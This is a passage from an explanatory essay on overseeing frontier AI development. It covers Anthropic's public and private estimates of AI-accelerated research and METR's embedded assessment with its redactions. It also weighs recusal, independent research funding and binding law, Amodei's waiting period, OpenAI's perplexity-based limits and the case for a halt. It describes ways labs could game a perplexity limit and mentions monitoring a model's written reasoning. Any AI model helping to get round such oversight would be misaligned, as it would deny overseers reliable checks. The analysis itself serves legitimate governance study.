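Numerical thresholds also create a temptation to present an uncertain estimate as clearly below the threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its policy imposes new duties when the pace of progress doubles. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. The public statement was more confident than the private report, though it was not a lie.

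### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators help counter selective attention because they can look for evidence that a company would rather ignore. Amodei conceded in September that Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models but is still "choosing what to include and omit", a remark that Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

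METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an outside group can learn a lot about an AI developer but may be able to share little of it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on training methods, computing power, the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

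METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one score. That score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

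Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern, because publishing such information could undermine safety, but a company could give the same reason for withholding almost anything about its research.

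METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the evidence METR could not discuss. Legislators could read it in confidence, which would address Anthropic's worry about its competitors.

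There are signs that METR reviews companies' claims critically. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR criticized the survey's sample size and question wording, and cited its own earlier research showing that people answer such surveys unreliably. Five days after the November assessment came out, Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold. The company had already been changing its warnings to investors, so METR may not have caused the declaration.

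Amodei wants this kind of access to become permanent. In September he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like that of its employees. They would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei reported that by the end of November the company had begun working with them.

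He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave, and their agency can order it to change what it does. Evaluators at Anthropic have neither protection unless a law provides it. They may also come to share their hosts' views, as Ivan Vendrov's doubts gave way to his colleagues' confidence. For a similar reason, American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years, and AI evaluators could rotate much faster.

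### Decisions by people with no shares

Evaluators can estimate a risk, but someone still has to decide whether to accept it. American federal judges must withdraw from any case in which they have a financial interest, however small. At a frontier lab, many of the people who approve a training run own shares whose value depends on it. Under a similar recusal rule, employees with shares could present the evidence, but only people without shares would decide.

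Anthropic has part of such a system. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares, can choose some of the company's directors and, since April 2026, request outside reviews. This falls short of recusal because the trustees do not decide whether to train or release a particular model.

OpenAI's history shows how recusal could fail. In November 2023 its nonprofit board, most of whose members had no stake in the company, dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Besides money, loyalty to Altman and the board's poor explanation probably influenced them. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him, but they could not make their decision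 last because the company was worth little without its staff.

Money is only one source of bias. Joseph Rotblat's colleagues on the atomic bomb project had no ownership stake in it, but he thought that curiosity and worries about their careers kept many of them working on it. Directors without shares may also know too little to question the experts who brief them, so they would need technical advisers who do not work for the company.

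### Research that the labs do not pay for

Researchers at a lab can be scrupulous and still spend their time on questions that suit their employer. Medicine has the same problem. Andreas Lundh and colleagues found in a 2017 Cochrane review that studies sponsored by drug and device companies reported favourable results about 27 per cent more often than other studies. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. A sponsor can get an advantage without falsifying anything, for example by comparing its drug with a weak alternative.

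Independent researchers can ask whether a lab's preferred safeguard would work on a superintelligence, or whether the lab should be building one at all. But they often need access to frontier models, which the labs can refuse, and funding independent of the labs is hard to find. Jaan Tallinn, for example, has funded both safety research and Anthropic. Anthropic's founders and many early employees have pledged shares to charity. If those shares fund outside research, grants to Anthropic's critics may depend on its share price.

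Governments could make safety researchers less financially dependent on AI labs by requiring the labs to pay into a research fund in proportion to what they spend on training, and letting people outside the industry choose the grants. Drug companies already pay the US Food and Drug Administration to review their products. Some critics think these fees have made the agency too eager to please the companies, so the research fund would need an income that did not depend on the labs' goodwill.

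### Binding law

A lab can withdraw from most of these arrangements when they become expensive. Legal requirements remove that choice. They also reduce the fear that a careful company will lose to a careless one, since both must follow the same rules.

Amodei proposed in November that American law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and controls on the overall pace of development. He wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas. He also thinks a company should remain liable for harm it carelessly causes, even if it has obeyed every AI law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. Liability works better for ordinary accidents than for the worst ones, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed most of the people who could sue.

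Legislators are slow, though. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-talking tree. Companies can also shape the laws meant to restrain them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the draft Anthropic circulated in October would have made the Commerce Department effectively the only agency able to stop a model. A developer would then have had to persuade only one agency, in a government that wants its own companies to lead the world. Legislators could lower this risk by giving several agencies the power to stop a model and writing the conditions for using that power into the law.

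### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps. Embedded evaluators come first, because they could verify whatever the companies later agree to. Labs in democratic countries would then set common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says that pacing means companies take enough time to make each model safe and outsiders confirm they have done so, not that technical progress halts.

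The second essay is more specific, proposing that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research on its successors. Amodei calls this wait a "control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day trial, during which it won't use a new frontier model in research meant to make future models more capable.

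As a hypothetical example, suppose a new model would let researchers work 20 per cent faster than the old one. If they have to keep using the old model for 14 days, they lose less than three days of progress, measured at the old pace. If the new model would triple their speed, they lose 28 days. The rule therefore has little effect in normal times and a larger one when AI is speeding up research dangerously, as intended.

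The effect may still be too small. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might improve itself. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were short because research continued with the best AI already in use, which was only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the forecast is right, a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year, so most of the time he wants would have to come from his other proposals.

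The 14-day trial also leaves Anthropic to decide what counts as capabilities research. RLHF began as alignment research and helped make ChatGPT a success, so the company could easily, in good faith, classify commercially useful work as safety work. An embedded evaluator could check those decisions.

### OpenAI's shared measure of progress

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed tying limits to how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a piece of text such as a word or part of one. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen. The lower the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, the larger its penalty. Pretraining loss is the average penalty, so a lower loss means better predictions. Loss can also be expressed as perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it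 were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's abilities come from this one process, so the loss can track progress no matter how much of the research AI does. Publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer view of its position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. The figures cover 13 models, tested on code that OpenAI wrote for itself. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

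Pachocki proposed two principles for the industry. First, developers should agree on how to evaluate the next generation of models and how to look for flaws in the argument that each one is safe. Second, they should set common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current method of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects major new abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. If he is using natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, the model would then be about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

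This measure can mislead when used to compare companies because, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of 1 in 16. One treats the word as a single token and scores a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1 in 4, and scores 4, although it predicts the word no better. Comparing the scores directly would therefore put Anthropic much closer to any limit. Measuring the loss per character on a shared set of documents would remove most of this difference.

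A limit on pretraining does not cover later training either. Labs improve a pretrained model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing well on practice tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. A lab at its pretraining limit could put more effort into this later stage, which has its own alignment problems. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that current pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

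A company could also cheat. As an extreme example, Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Researchers could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then use them to advance suddenly when it ended. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, since companies could improve a real standard once it existed. Pachocki does not say who would judge whether a company had kept to the rules. Larsen and colleagues would appoint an independent body to do so, and would also limit new training methods.

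### Whether the plans suit their authors

Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspects that the talk of pacing is partly commercially motivated, because spending billions to build the biggest model may no longer be the best way to sell AI. A shared slowdown would let the leading labs save money while keeping their positions. Amodei himself says that coordination would give companies time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the second essay. Investors evidently did not expect the plan to hurt the company much, though a safer company may also be worth more.

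Each lab's objections to the other's plan also serve its own interests, but a self-serving proposal can still be the best one available. OpenAI proposed a measure that would not limit reinforcement learning and, if the labs were compared carelessly, would restrict Anthropic first. Anthropic's chief science officer replied that the measure has serious drawbacks. Those drawbacks are real, and a waiting period would restrict Anthropic at least as much as its rivals, because its models already do a growing share of its research.

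The conduct of Anthropic and OpenAI so far is mildly encouraging. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and called OpenAI's disclosure a valuable contribution. This partly answers Shaya Zarkesh's complaint that Amodei had dismissed the disclosure. The evidence of good faith would be stronger if each company accepted the limit it finds less convenient.

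Pacing could also give labs a new reason to continue. A lab that waits 14 days can tell regulators, recruits and its own staff that it is building at a responsible speed, even if the wait changes almost nothing. Amodei's waiting period is especially open to this use because it ends on a set date, whatever researchers have found. Pachocki's limit would last until researchers reached a milestone, but a company could declare the milestone reached too early. Labs could reduce both dangers by combining the proposals, waiting a minimum period and resuming only once outside evaluators agree that the safety work has succeeded. This would partly answer the charge of rationalization, because a lab that gains from building could no longer decide by itself that it was safe to continue.

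### The case for a halt

Some critics think no speed is safe. The mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is. Slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour would not be enough, because the driver needs to stop. After reading Amodei's second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been a more accurate figure than 50 for the speed Anthropic was offering. If AI needed six more generations to reach superintelligence, which Häggström considers optimistic, the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

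The comparison is persuasive if researchers cannot tell how close the danger is. Amodei would reply that they can get better at judging this as they proceed, because they learn a great deal about alignment from current models. But they could keep studying those models during a halt, so his reply is a reason to continue research, not to train more capable systems.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a more detailed plan. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in the United States alone cannot be enough. Lifland therefore proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies should resume only if that failed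 and China's leaders seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

A halt would also deal with self-serving judgement more thoroughly than any other safeguard. A lab could not interpret a threshold in its own favour or present capabilities work as safety research if nobody was allowed to train a more capable model.

But a pause would use up part of America's lead before anyone knew whether China would respond, and inspectors might miss a secret project. These objections, like Amodei's own, would matter even if he had no company to protect.

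Progress could also build up during a halt. Suppose labs stop for a year while researchers keep finding better methods, then advance at twice the old speed the next year. After two years, their models are as capable as they would have been without the halt. Society gets an extra year with the weaker models but has half the time to adjust to the stronger ones. Larsen and colleagues accept this trade unless the later rush does more harm than the extra time does good. Lifting the halt gradually would reduce the rush.

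Defenders of a halt also have to say when it should end. Häggström's driver can set off again when the fog clears, but researchers have no agreed test for whether they understand superintelligence well enough to build it. Companies with idle data centres and investors waiting for returns would be the first to claim that they understood it well enough. A government that imposed a halt would still need evaluators whom those companies could not pay or dismiss.
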